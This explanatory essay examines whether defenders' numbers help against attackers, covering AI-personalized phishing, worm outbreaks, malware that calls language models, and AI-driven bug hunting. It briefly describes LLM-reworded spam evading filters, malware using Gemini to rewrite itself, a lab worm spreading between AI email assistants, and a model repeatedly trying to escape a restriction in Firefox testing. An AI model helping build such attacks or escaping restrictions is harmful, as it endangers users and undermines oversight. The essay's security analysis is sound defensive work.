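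| Message | Clicks in the trial with 112 participants | Clicks in the automated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |
| Human experts or rules | 69–79% | 54% |

In the automated trial, AI alone did as well as the experts, and human help added almost nothing. But the gap narrowed partly because the human messages did worse than in the other trial. The trials also used different participants and messages, so the table can't show exactly how much AI improved.

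*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), a much larger trial with 7,700 participants, separated the effect of good writing from that of personal detail. Given only an email address, an AI system searched the web for information about its owner and wrote a message tailored to that person. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or a model had written the generic ones. The AI's advantage therefore came from learning about each person rather than from fluent writing. This research used to take an attacker's time, but the AI did it at minimal added cost.

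How much personal detail matters is less clear. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages with four levels of personalization. Participants rated the most personalized messages 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalized, on a scale from 0 to 100. This gain is modest, and participants only rated messages and said what they would do, so the study did not test actual deception.

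If filters stop the same share of personalized messages as of generic ones, tripling the click rate gets an attacker as many extra clicks as tripling the number of messages that reach inboxes. To cancel that gain, filters would have to let through only a third as many messages, and whether they can depends heavily on the filter.

Filters that rely on wording can fail badly when spam is reworded. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter that includes a Bayesian component, let through up to 73.7% of spam messages that researchers had reworded with a language model. A simpler method that replaced words from a dictionary got spam past it at most 0.4% of the time. Rewording with the language model cost 0.17 cents per message, or $1,700 per million, over twenty times what Storm's competitors charged for delivery. A bulk advertiser who reworded every message would need each one to be more than twenty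 times as effective to justify the expense, but the expense hardly matters to a thief hoping to take thousands of dollars from one company.

Newer filters do better. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) trained a small model only on ordinary email and older phishing, then tested it on 333 AI-written spear-phishing messages. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, was 91%. So AI-written phishing still had enough in common with older phishing for the filter to recognize most of it. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested large language models on 3,300 real emails and 19,800 AI-made variants, and found that they could detect phishing without special training but had trouble telling spam from legitimate mail. That limits how strict a filter can be, because users who keep losing real messages will stop trusting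 it.

These experiments tested how well software classifies messages, not how well a large email provider protects its users. A provider can also check the sender's history, the links and what other recipients reported, and rewording a message changes none of those. But reports help less when each person receives a different message, because nobody else has a copy to report. The provider then has to recognize the attack the first time, unless the attacker reuses an account or website that someone has already reported.

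## How did defenders keep up with worms and mass-produced malware?

A spam filter can let the first few copies of a message through without much harm, but malware, which is software written to damage, spy on or take over computers, can do serious harm with its first copy. Worms are malware that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. To stop a worm, defenders need a short response latency, which is the time between when an attack or flaw could be known and when potential victims are protected. Defenders needed about a day to work out a full set of repairs in 1988, but in 2003 they had about two minutes to respond.

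### The Morris worm

On the evening of November 2, 1988, a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began to spread through the Internet. The Internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and laboratories. The worm destroyed no files, but it copied itself so often that many machines became too busy to use. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is poorly supported, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. That figure took an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were infected and applied it to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users elsewhere estimated 1,000 to 3,000.

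Nobody was in charge of the response. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) describe their team at MIT as one of a handful of groups that reverse-engineered the worm. Spafford (1989) recounts in *The Internet Worm* that a group at Berkeley published interim steps to slow the worm less than 12 hours after its discovery, and that by about nine that evening the group had posted patches for all the flaws it exploited. Most sites were clean within two days.

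This was a best-shot success, because a few experts solved the problem for everyone while the Internet's other half a million or so users contributed little. Getting the solution to them was harder. Many sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which cut them off from the repairs. Some administrators learned of the worm from newspapers or television, and one of the main sources of advice was a mailing list that Spafford had put together himself. GAO found that staff at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, received conflicting instructions and had no expert who could tell which to trust. More than a month later, several computer manufacturers reportedly still had not supplied patches, and one explained that it had to prepare about 12 versions of each.

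The US Defense Department's research agency soon set up a permanent emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate future responses.

### Code Red and Slammer

In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, reaching 2,000 new ones a minute at its peak (David Moore, Shannon and Brown, *Code-Red*, 2002). On June 18, 31 days before the outbreak, Microsoft had published a bulletin urging administrators to install a patch for the flaw the worm exploited (Microsoft, 2001).

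Moore and colleagues then checked 10,000 of the infected machines each day to see who had installed the patch. In late July the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day, although news reports widely predicted that the worm would return on August 1. After it did return, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%. Infections also rose and fell with office hours, which suggested that many of the machines were desktop computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. Those users would still count as defenders under the claim that nearly everyone with a computer has to protect it.

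Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described Code Red's growth with an equation that biologists use for epidemics:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the proportion of vulnerable machines the worm has infected, t is time, and da/dt is how fast that proportion is growing. K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per unit of time at the start. The proportion still uninfected, (1 − a), is close to 1 at first, so the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals of ln 2 / K, or about 0.69 / K. Later, growth slows because most attempts reach machines the worm has already infected.

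In Code Red's July outbreak, K was about 1.8 per hour, so the number of infected machines doubled every 23 minutes. When the worm returned in August, K was 0.7. Code Red tried addresses at random, so each attempt was less likely to succeed when fewer machines were vulnerable. Each person who installed the patch therefore also slowed the worm's spread to unpatched machines. Having many defenders helps in this way as long as they act before the outbreak.

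Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, left no time to act during one. It infected at least 75,000 machines, including more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes, and Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, put its early doubling time at 8.5 seconds. The equation shows how long each worm would need if it started from a single machine:

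| Share of vulnerable machines infected | Code Red (360,000 machines) | Slammer (75,000 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 h 33 min | 1 min 21 s |
| 10% | 5 h 53 min | 1 min 51 s |
| 50% | 7 h 6 min | 2 min 18 s |
| 90% | 8 h 20 min | 2 min 45 s |

An administrator who noticed the Slammer worm when it had infected 1% of its eventual victims would have had 83 seconds before it reached 90%. In that time, she would have had to work out what was happening, decide what to block and get thousands of other networks to block it too. Ten thousand administrators could not have done this faster, because each would have needed several minutes just to understand the problem.

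The real worm slowed down after about three minutes because its own traffic clogged the networks. The published doubling time is probably too long, though, because Moore and colleagues also give the growth rate K as about 7 per minute, which implies doubling every 6 seconds and 90% infection in under two minutes.

People responded quickly by human standards. Many sites were filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, reports that this did nothing to limit the spread because nearly every susceptible machine was already infected. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but its flood of traffic led to canceled flights and disabled cash machines. The patch had been available for about six months. Nobody identified the worm's author, whose programming the researchers judged decent but unremarkable. Much of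 the code came from an exploit that somebody else had published, and the author's additions contained mistakes.

### How fast and how widely containment had to act

If people were too slow to stop a worm, machines might be able to block it automatically. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated two ways of doing this. The first blocked every address known to be infected, like a spam blocklist. The second identified the worm's content once, then blocked anything that matched it.

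In simulations, keeping a worm like Code Red to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours required address blocking to begin within 20 minutes of each infection. Content filtering could wait two hours, because a single description of the worm was enough to block every copy. For a worm that made ten times as many attempts per second, keeping it to 10% of machines required address blocking within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. The simulated Code Red spread somewhat faster than the real one, so the true deadlines may have been a little looser. But scaling the 18 minutes to Slammer's speed and smaller number of targets leaves defenders just over two minutes, close to the figure in the table above.

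Those deadlines assume that every network takes part. When three quarters of customer networks filtered the simulated Code Red after two hours, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. When the 40 best-connected Internet providers filtered it instead, it infected less than 5%. Those providers carry traffic between other people's networks, so they can stop a worm before it reaches networks that don't filter. Defenders' location mattered much more than their number in another comparison too, where more than 5,000 filtering networks at the edge of the Internet did much worse than 100 large providers near its center.

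Even those 100 providers could not keep infections from the faster worm below 18%, no matter how quickly they reacted. They covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but the worm still spread through the remaining 0.3%.

### Conficker and WannaCry

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and infected several million computers. Each day the infected machines checked a new list of web addresses for orders from the worm's owners. Security companies, researchers and the organizations that manage Internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which tried to take control of those addresses first. The worm initially generated 250 addresses a day, and volunteers could keep up. In March 2009 the owners switched to a version that generated 50,000 a day, spread over more than 100 top-level domains, most of which belonged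 to individual countries.

The group now had a weakest-link problem, since a single uncooperative registry could let the owners back in. It still did very well, and in a review published in 2011 it named keeping the owners from controlling the infected machines as its greatest success. It said its greatest failure was not cleaning those machines. A small, well-connected group could block the owners' orders, but it couldn't make millions of people repair their computers.

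WannaCry, a ransomware worm, struck on May 12, 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 canceled appointments. All the infected health organizations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

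One person, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread within hours. He registered a web address he had found in the program, hoping to track infections, and the worm turned out to shut itself down whenever that address responded. This was another best-shot success, but he was lucky that the attackers had left such a switch in place.

| Worm | Computers infected | Age of the patch at the outbreak |
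|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | perhaps 1,000 to 6,000 | none; full set about a day later |
| Code Red (2001) | 359,000 | 31 days |
| Slammer (2003) | at least 75,000 | about 6 months |
| Conficker (2008) | several million | about 4 weeks |
| WannaCry (2017) | more than 200,000 | 59 days |

In the last four cases, defenders had already found the flaw and written the patch, and they only had to install it. But the list is biased because it contains only worms that succeeded. Nobody can count the outbreaks prevented when enough people installed a patch in time.

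### Signatures and automatic variation

Most malware spreads less dramatically than a worm, but there is far more of it. At first, antivirus companies handled it much as the content filters in *Internet Quarantine* handled worms. An analyst studied a malicious file, picked out a pattern that harmless files were unlikely to contain, and added this signature to a list that customers' computers downloaded. If she spent an hour on the file and the company protected ten million machines, that came to less than a thousandth of a second of her time per machine.

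Attackers responded with software that altered each copy of their malware so that the old signature no longer matched. Moore and colleagues had noted that, in the extreme case, each infected machine needs its own signature, and content filtering becomes no better than blocking addresses one at a time. For Code Red, that would have cut defenders' deadline from two hours to 20 minutes.

Counts of new malware then rose sharply. The antivirus company Kaspersky has said it saw one new virus an hour in 1994, one a minute in 2006 and one a second in 2011. It counted 315,000 new malicious files a day in 2013 and about 500,000 a day in 2025. That is roughly a 20,000-fold increase since 1994, and there is no reason to think the number of attackers grew nearly as much.

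These figures count distinct files, called samples, and are a poor measure of the number of attacks. A gang that sends a slightly different file to each of 100,000 people adds 100,000 samples with one campaign. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers with very few samples. Microsoft reported in 2017 that 96% of the malicious files its antivirus program blocked had appeared on only one computer, so a signature for one of those files would have protected nobody else.

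No company could hire enough analysts to read half a million files a day, so they automated the analysis. Their systems run suspicious files on isolated computers, record what happens and group files that act alike. Antivirus software also began to monitor how programs behave on customers' machines. A program that rapidly locks thousands of documents looks like ransomware whatever its file contains. An attacker can change the file more easily than the behavior, because locking documents is the program's purpose.

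The third change was the cloud lookup, which checks an unfamiliar file with the antivirus company's servers before the computer runs it. Once the servers classify a file as malicious for one customer, they can protect the others within seconds. Microsoft said that in March 2018 its software blocked more than 80,000 copies of a program that secretly used victims' computers to produce cryptocurrency, and over 400,000 more in the next 12 hours. Microsoft was describing its own product, but no process that waited for an analyst could have worked that fast.

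Copying a defense to millions of machines also copies its mistakes. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Testing each update for a day would probably have prevented the crash, but it would also have delayed protection against every new attack by a day.

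### Why fast worms became rare

Changes to ordinary computers probably did more than automatic analysis to make worms like Slammer rare after the mid-2000s. Automatic analysis can't explain the decline, because Slammer would have spread too fast for most of it. In 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default. A firewall blocks connections that the computer didn't request, so a worm trying addresses at random gets no response. If firewalls had hidden 99% of Slammer's targets, K would also have fallen by 99%, and the worm would have doubled every 14 minutes instead of every 8.5 seconds. Home routers had a similar effect. Automatic updates shortened the time that a flaw was useful, and newer versions of Windows made many flaws harder to exploit reliably.

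Criminals also came to prefer stealthier attacks. Slammer drew worldwide attention within minutes and earned its author nothing. Someone who wants to steal passwords, send spam or hold a company to ransom does better with access that nobody notices.

Defenders deserve less credit for the quiet if criminals simply lost interest in worms, and events in 2017 suggest that this was part of the reason. Six weeks after WannaCry, and 105 days after the patch, a worm called NotPetya spread partly through the same flaw and caused damage that the White House later put at $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Attackers who didn't mind the attention could evidently still spread destructive worms.

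Defenders' numbers helped somewhat, since a large market paid for antivirus research and every patched machine slowed Code Red a little. But defenders already vastly outnumbered worm authors in 2003, and that did not help them against Slammer. Afterwards, a few companies changed the default settings on hundreds of millions of machines, most of whose owners never made a decision about it.

### Malware that calls AI models

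Some malware now sends requests to a language model while running. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported a program, LameHug, that attackers had emailed to government officials. It used an open-weight model on a commercial hosting service to generate commands for collecting documents. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. But its requests were written in advance, so the program could do little to adapt to what it found.

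A month later the security company ESET announced that it had discovered ransomware driven by a language model. It was a prototype by researchers at New York University, who estimated that a complete attack would use 23,000 tokens, which would cost about 70 cents at commercial prices. In November Google described PromptFlux, an experimental program designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code. One version was designed to do this every hour. Google said that PromptFlux could not yet compromise a victim's device or network, and shut down the accounts connected with it. In February 2026 ESET reported Android malware that used Gemini to keep itself running, but had not seen it on its customers' phones.

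In 2024, researchers built Morris II, a worm that spread between AI email assistants, but they tested it only in a laboratory. None of these programs came close to the scale of Code Red or WannaCry.

Rewriting a malicious file every hour gives attackers only a limited advantage, because most malicious files were already unique in 2017 and defenders had stopped relying on signatures alone. A program that changed its behavior to suit each machine would be a bigger problem for defenders. Attackers who rely on a hosted model are also vulnerable, as spammers were when they relied on a few banks, because the company that runs the model can see the requests and close the account. Attackers can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own hardware. A worm that carried its own model would need to find computers powerful enough to run it, and the coding model that Meta released in October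 2026 still needs a high-end desktop.

Such a worm would also be slow. Slammer made about 4,000 attempts a second from each infected machine, while a language model may need seconds or minutes to study a single target. But Slammer could infect only machines with one particular flaw, and patching that flaw made a machine immune. A worm that looked for a different way into each machine could infect many patched machines.

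## How much do numbers help in the search for software flaws?

Code Red, Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry all exploited flaws that defenders had already found and patched. A zero-day is harder to stop because no patch exists yet. Defenders can design software so that a single flaw does little damage, but otherwise they have to find the flaw before an attacker uses it.

A large group should be good at finding software flaws, since success depends mostly on the total effort spent searching. The protection gained from each extra hour depends on how many flaws there are and whether attackers and defenders tend to find the same ones.

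### Paddy and Brian

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson made up an example in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* to show how little a lead in numbers might help. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to steal a list of informers. Brian works for the army and has to find the bugs in its software before Paddy does. The software has 1,000,000 bugs, and a tester takes a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and information from allied governments, which together are equivalent to 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

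In Anderson's example, the software has a million bugs and testing finds about one per thousand hours. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, the defender, tests for 10,000,000 hours and finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's bug. Anderson gave the results as 100,000 bugs and 10%, but Brian would need 100,000,000 hours to achieve those. The correction slightly strengthens Anderson's point. Although Brian works 10,000 hours for each of Paddy's, Paddy still almost certainly has a bug that Brian doesn't know about.

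Brian's chance of having found Paddy's bug depends on how his own testing hours compare with the billion hours it takes to find a particular bug, not on how far he leads Paddy. If Paddy tested for only ten hours a year, Brian would have a million times as many hours. Paddy would then have only about a 1% chance of finding a bug in the first year, but any bug he found would still have a 99% chance of being new to Brian.

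Anderson considered three things that might help Brian. One was that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs 100 times as many hours to find a useful one. Anderson didn't think this would help Brian much, because Paddy could recruit 100 volunteers or trade information with other groups. In 2026, Paddy could also run 100 AI agents.

The second possibility is that one change removes many bugs at once, which helps Brian far more than extra testing. If he doubles his hours, the chance that Paddy's bug is new to him falls from 99% to 98%. If he instead removes half of the bugs, Paddy finds only half as many. Brian would need about 70 times his original hours to get the same result by testing. Google's Android system has seen this kind of change. A survey of AI and software flaws by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reports that memory errors fell from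 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, and attributes the drop to programming languages that prevent such errors.

Anderson's third solution was to make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find every bug in it. He doubted that software companies would do this, because it would make writing applications for their products harder.

### What happens if both sides search harder

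Anderson didn't work out what would happen if both sides increased their efforts, but his assumptions give an answer. Suppose AI multiplies both men's hours by k. Paddy then finds about k bugs. The chance that Brian has missed any particular bug is e^(−0.01k), where e is about 2.718, so the number of bugs that only Paddy holds is about

k × e^(−0.01k).

| Hours multiplied by | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Bugs Paddy finds | Bugs only Paddy holds |
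|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 63% | 100 | 37 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 500 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 1,000 | 0.05 |

Brian has the same lead of 10,000 to 1 in every row, but the outcome for him goes from bad to much worse to very good. At first, more searching helps Paddy because almost everything he finds is new to Brian. Paddy does best when both search 100 times as much. After that, Brian has found so many bugs that he has already fixed most of the ones Paddy finds. Even in the last row, Brian has missed about 45 bugs, but Paddy's 1,000 discoveries are unlikely to include any of them.

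Both sides must multiply their hours by about 650 before Brian is as safe as he was at the start, and he benefits only beyond that point. His original 10,000,000 hours are a year's work for about 5,000 full-time employees, so reaching that point would take more than three million people testing one product. That is over half of the 5.5 million security workers ISC2 counted in all the countries it covered. No army could hire that many testers, but it might be able to run that many AI copies.

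If only Paddy multiplies his hours by 100, he finds 99 bugs that Brian misses. If only Brian does, the expected number of bugs that Paddy finds and Brian misses falls to about 0.4.

These figures assume that the two men search independently, that all bugs are equally hard to find, that nobody adds new ones, and that Brian fixes everything he finds immediately. The last assumption is especially generous to Brian. Anderson joked that Microsoft would start ignoring him because he sent so many reports. Something similar has happened to AI companies that report flaws in bulk. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to the maintainers of other organizations' software, who had fixed 165 of the flaws, or 5%, according to Lbath and colleagues. If Brian got only 5% of his discoveries fixed, Paddy would still have 97 usable bugs in the row where he now has 37. Some of Anthropic's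 reports were probably recent, so the share may rise.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found the same rise and fall in a simpler model. They wanted to know how the offense-defense balance changes when both sides invest more. Their formula for zero-days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

N is the total number of vulnerabilities in the defender's systems. A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's, both measured so that one unit finds one vulnerability on average. S is the number of zero-days the attacker acquires, and E[S] is its expected value. The first part of the formula, min(N, A), is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds. It is the smaller of N and A because nobody can find more vulnerabilities than exist. The fraction is the share of all vulnerabilities that the defender has missed.

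Suppose there are 100 flaws and the defender makes ten times as much effort as the attacker:

| Attacker's effort (A) | Defender's effort (D) | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 80 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When the attacker and defender both multiply their effort by five, the attacker's zero-days nearly triple, but when both multiply it by ten, the attacker has none left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early stage gap exploitation, because the attacker exploits the places the defender hasn't covered. In the later stage, saturation, the defender has found nearly all the flaws. They compare the defender's search to building a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.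 In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, fortifications that France had built along only part of its frontier.

The defender's lead helps in this model. If the two sides made equal efforts on a program with 100 flaws, the attacker's zero-days would peak at 25, when each side had found half of the flaws. With a lead of ten to one, the peak is 2.5. A defender who leads by R to 1 in a program with N flaws faces a peak of N/(4R). A lead of 10,000 to 1 would keep the peak below one zero-day in a program with 100 flaws, but allow 25 in a program with a million. We can't infer much about safety from the ratio of defenders to attackers without also knowing how many flaws the software has.

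Saturation is probably harder than in the model, where the defender never finds the same flaw twice. If she searches at random, as Brian does, she finds only 63 of the 100 flaws with her first 100 units of effort. In the last row of the table, the attacker would then have about 3.5 zero-days instead of none. Both sides would have to multiply their original efforts by about 35 before that number fell back to 0.9. Garfinkel and Dafoe tested several changes to their assumptions, including diminishing returns on effort, and concluded that the basic pattern still held.

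They also identify four conditions that together guarantee the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point stops attacks there. For zero-days, this means that a flaw the defender has found is no longer any use to the attacker.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point that the defender hasn't covered well.
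- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something significant if it succeeds at even one.

The second condition is the hardest to satisfy. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it holds for missile defense. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average 4% of the missiles get through, so with the same two-to-one lead, 0.4 missiles get through out of ten but 40 get through out of 1,000. The ship would eventually be safe if it could fill the surrounding air with interceptors, but they would get in each other's way.

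For software, the second condition holds only if defenders can find nearly all the flaws and keep up with new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought better automatic tools could help attackers at first, because the tools would have the same effect as more effort by both sides. But they noted that tools might lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws more often than human ingenuity did, which would favor defenders from the start.

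### Do two searchers find the same flaws?

Before AI, different searchers usually found different flaws. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that an attacker was unlikely to already have a flaw that a defender found. If so, defensive searching did little to reduce attackers' supply of zero-days.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation used a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits to estimate that others discovered about 5.7% of such flaws each year. In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 reported flaws in programs such as Chrome and Android. They estimated that at least two parties had independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year.

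The two estimates differ partly because they cover different flaws. People who stockpile secret exploits choose ones they expect to last, while thousands of researchers look for flaws in Chrome and get paid for reporting them. Still, in both cases most flaws went a year without anyone else reporting them. That fits Anderson's example better than the idea that many defenders will soon find any flaw an attacker has.

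Low rates of rediscovery also made it reasonable to keep a reported flaw secret while the software's maker repaired it. Researchers commonly give the maker 90 days before they publish the details. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw in that time is about 1.4%.

AI has made duplicate discoveries more common, at least in some projects. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system, complained in May 2026 that reports of AI-found bugs had made the kernel's private security mailing list almost unmanageable. He blamed "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* describes the project's new rules, which require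 people to report AI-found bugs publicly. Keeping a bug private makes little sense if anyone with the same tool can find it.

The Firefox web browser's security team had noticed a similar increase two months earlier. Some outside researchers were finding bugs just before the team's own tools did and claiming rewards for them. In response, the team gave its tools seven days to find a flaw before an outsider could be paid for it, according to Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026).

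Neither project published a duplicate rate, so we can't tell how far the rate in 2026 has moved from the earlier 5.7% or 15% to 20%. The complaints also come from two of the most heavily searched programs in the world. Two people who run the same AI model on an obscure program might well find the same flaws, but perhaps only one person will ever look.

Experiments give a better idea of how much AI models' discoveries overlap. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten cheaper models to find 95 real flaws that their company's AI system had already discovered. For each flaw, they gave each model four tries and the files that contained the flaw, but no description of it. The best model found 65 of the 95. With a short briefing on how the code worked, all ten models found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11.

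All ten models found 21 of the flaws, and all ten missed 11. If the models had succeeded and failed independently, one would expect fewer than one flaw in each group. Much of the agreement is probably because some flaws are easier to find than others. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in the web languages JavaScript and PHP, while nine of the 11 that none found were in C, an older language that much basic software uses.

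The models also missed different flaws. One attempt by each of the four best models found an average of 68 flaws, slightly more than the 65 from four attempts by the best model alone. Results also varied between attempts by the same model, with a single attempt finding on average only 68% of what four found. A defender who scans her code once would therefore miss about a third of the flaws that an attacker could find by running the same model four times.

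*HoF-Bench* probably overstates how often searchers would find the same flaws in practice, because the models were told which files to examine and an AI system had already found every flaw. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. These models were also given the files to search. GPT-5.5 found two of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, but these results look more like the low overlap of the past.

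Repeating the same search can produce different results. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran AI models five times on the same code with the same instructions. When a model reported a flaw that a conventional scanning program had also flagged, the flaw usually appeared in all five of the model's runs. But of the 161 problems that only the models reported, 80 appeared in a single run and 22 in all five. Some of the 161 may have been false alarms.

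Greater overlap in the flaws people find helps defenders who act first, because their fixes remove more of what attackers would have found. But it also makes delay riskier, because someone else is more likely to know about a flaw that one person has reported. Lbath and colleagues recount that in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP's software within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. The custom of keeping reported flaws secret for 90 days was designed for a time when such cases were rare.

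Overlap can also mislead defenders about how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and checking what share of a second catch has tags. The same method can be used for flaws. If two testers each find 100 flaws and 80 are the same, each seems to have found 80% of the total, which would be about 125. But the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. When models keep reporting the same easy flaws, few seem to remain even if many hard ones are left, like the 11 in *HoF-Bench* that none of the ten models found.

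### Firefox and the size of the pool

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has given the most detailed public account of an attempt to find every flaw in a major program. It had relied for years on automatic testing, human experts and outside researchers. In early 2026 it searched the code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes. It then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and in April fixed another 271 flaws the model had found.

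Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes optimistically that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Until now, it argues, human experts could find flaws that automatic tools missed. That favored attackers, who could spend months of expert labor looking for a single flaw, while Mozilla had to protect the entire browser. If a machine can find everything an expert can, Mozilla can search the whole browser that thoroughly. Its staff had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but the AI model Mythos Preview couldn't.

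A finite number of flaws can still be too many to find. Anderson's example had a million bugs, and Brian was nowhere near finding them all. A model that can find every kind of flaw may also miss many individual examples, as the models in *HoF-Bench* did from one attempt to the next. Mozilla's claim therefore depends on how many flaws were left after the search.

A few weeks later, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) acknowledged that the company hadn't yet found all of Firefox's security bugs. Mozilla had fixed 423 in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. These included the 271 already announced and 41 that outsiders had reported. Mozilla's staff had found the other 111 with Mythos Preview, other AI models and older methods, in roughly equal shares. One of the bugs Mozilla described was 20 years old. Mozilla rated 180 of the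 271 as high severity, which means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them.

People kept finding flaws in Firefox after one strong model had searched it in the spring. Firefox 159, released in late October, contained 167 security fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). In November OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser (EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*), some of which may be among the 167. Unless programmers added all of these flaws afterwards, the spring search had missed some.

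These counts are not reliable evidence of a trend. Firefox moved to a faster release schedule in September, so 167 fixes in one release can't be compared directly with 423 in a month. Mozilla also used to group the flaws its own staff found, and Firefox 150 listed 316 bugs under three public identifiers. It now publishes a separate notice for each memory error (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). The number of notices would therefore rise sharply even if the number of bugs stayed the same.

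Records for other software also show "no sign of exhaustion so far", according to Lbath and colleagues. Organizations published 89,749 vulnerability records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. From July to October, people reported 6 to 11 times as many serious flaws at least ten years old per month as in 2025. However, Lbath and colleagues knew the age of the flawed code for only 2% to 3% of records outside the Linux kernel.

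These totals can't show how many flaws remain, because the amount of searching has also grown, and more searching can find more flaws even as fewer are left. A better measure would be the number of new flaws found per hour of equally good searching. That rate would have to fall steadily before defenders could claim to be near saturation.

Earlier research on that decline was inconclusive. Rescorla's study found no clear depletion in mature software. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter later studied OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security reviews, over seven and a half years. They found that reports of flaws that had been in the code from the beginning declined, but half of those flaws took at least 2.6 years to find (*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026)). Long, careful searching can evidently reduce the number of old flaws, though it took people years.

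An attacker may also need more than one of the flaws that remain. Firefox runs each website in a restricted process, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the code that displays pages usually needs a second flaw to escape the restrictions and take over the computer. If he has an independent 10% chance of having each kind, he has a 1% chance of having both. In such software, Garfinkel and Dafoe's fourth condition is too pessimistic for the defender, who can be fairly safe well before saturation. Mozilla's staff also saw Mythos Preview try repeatedly to escape in a way they had blocked with an earlier design change. They had made that change instead of fixing similar bugs one by one, much as Anderson had suggested.

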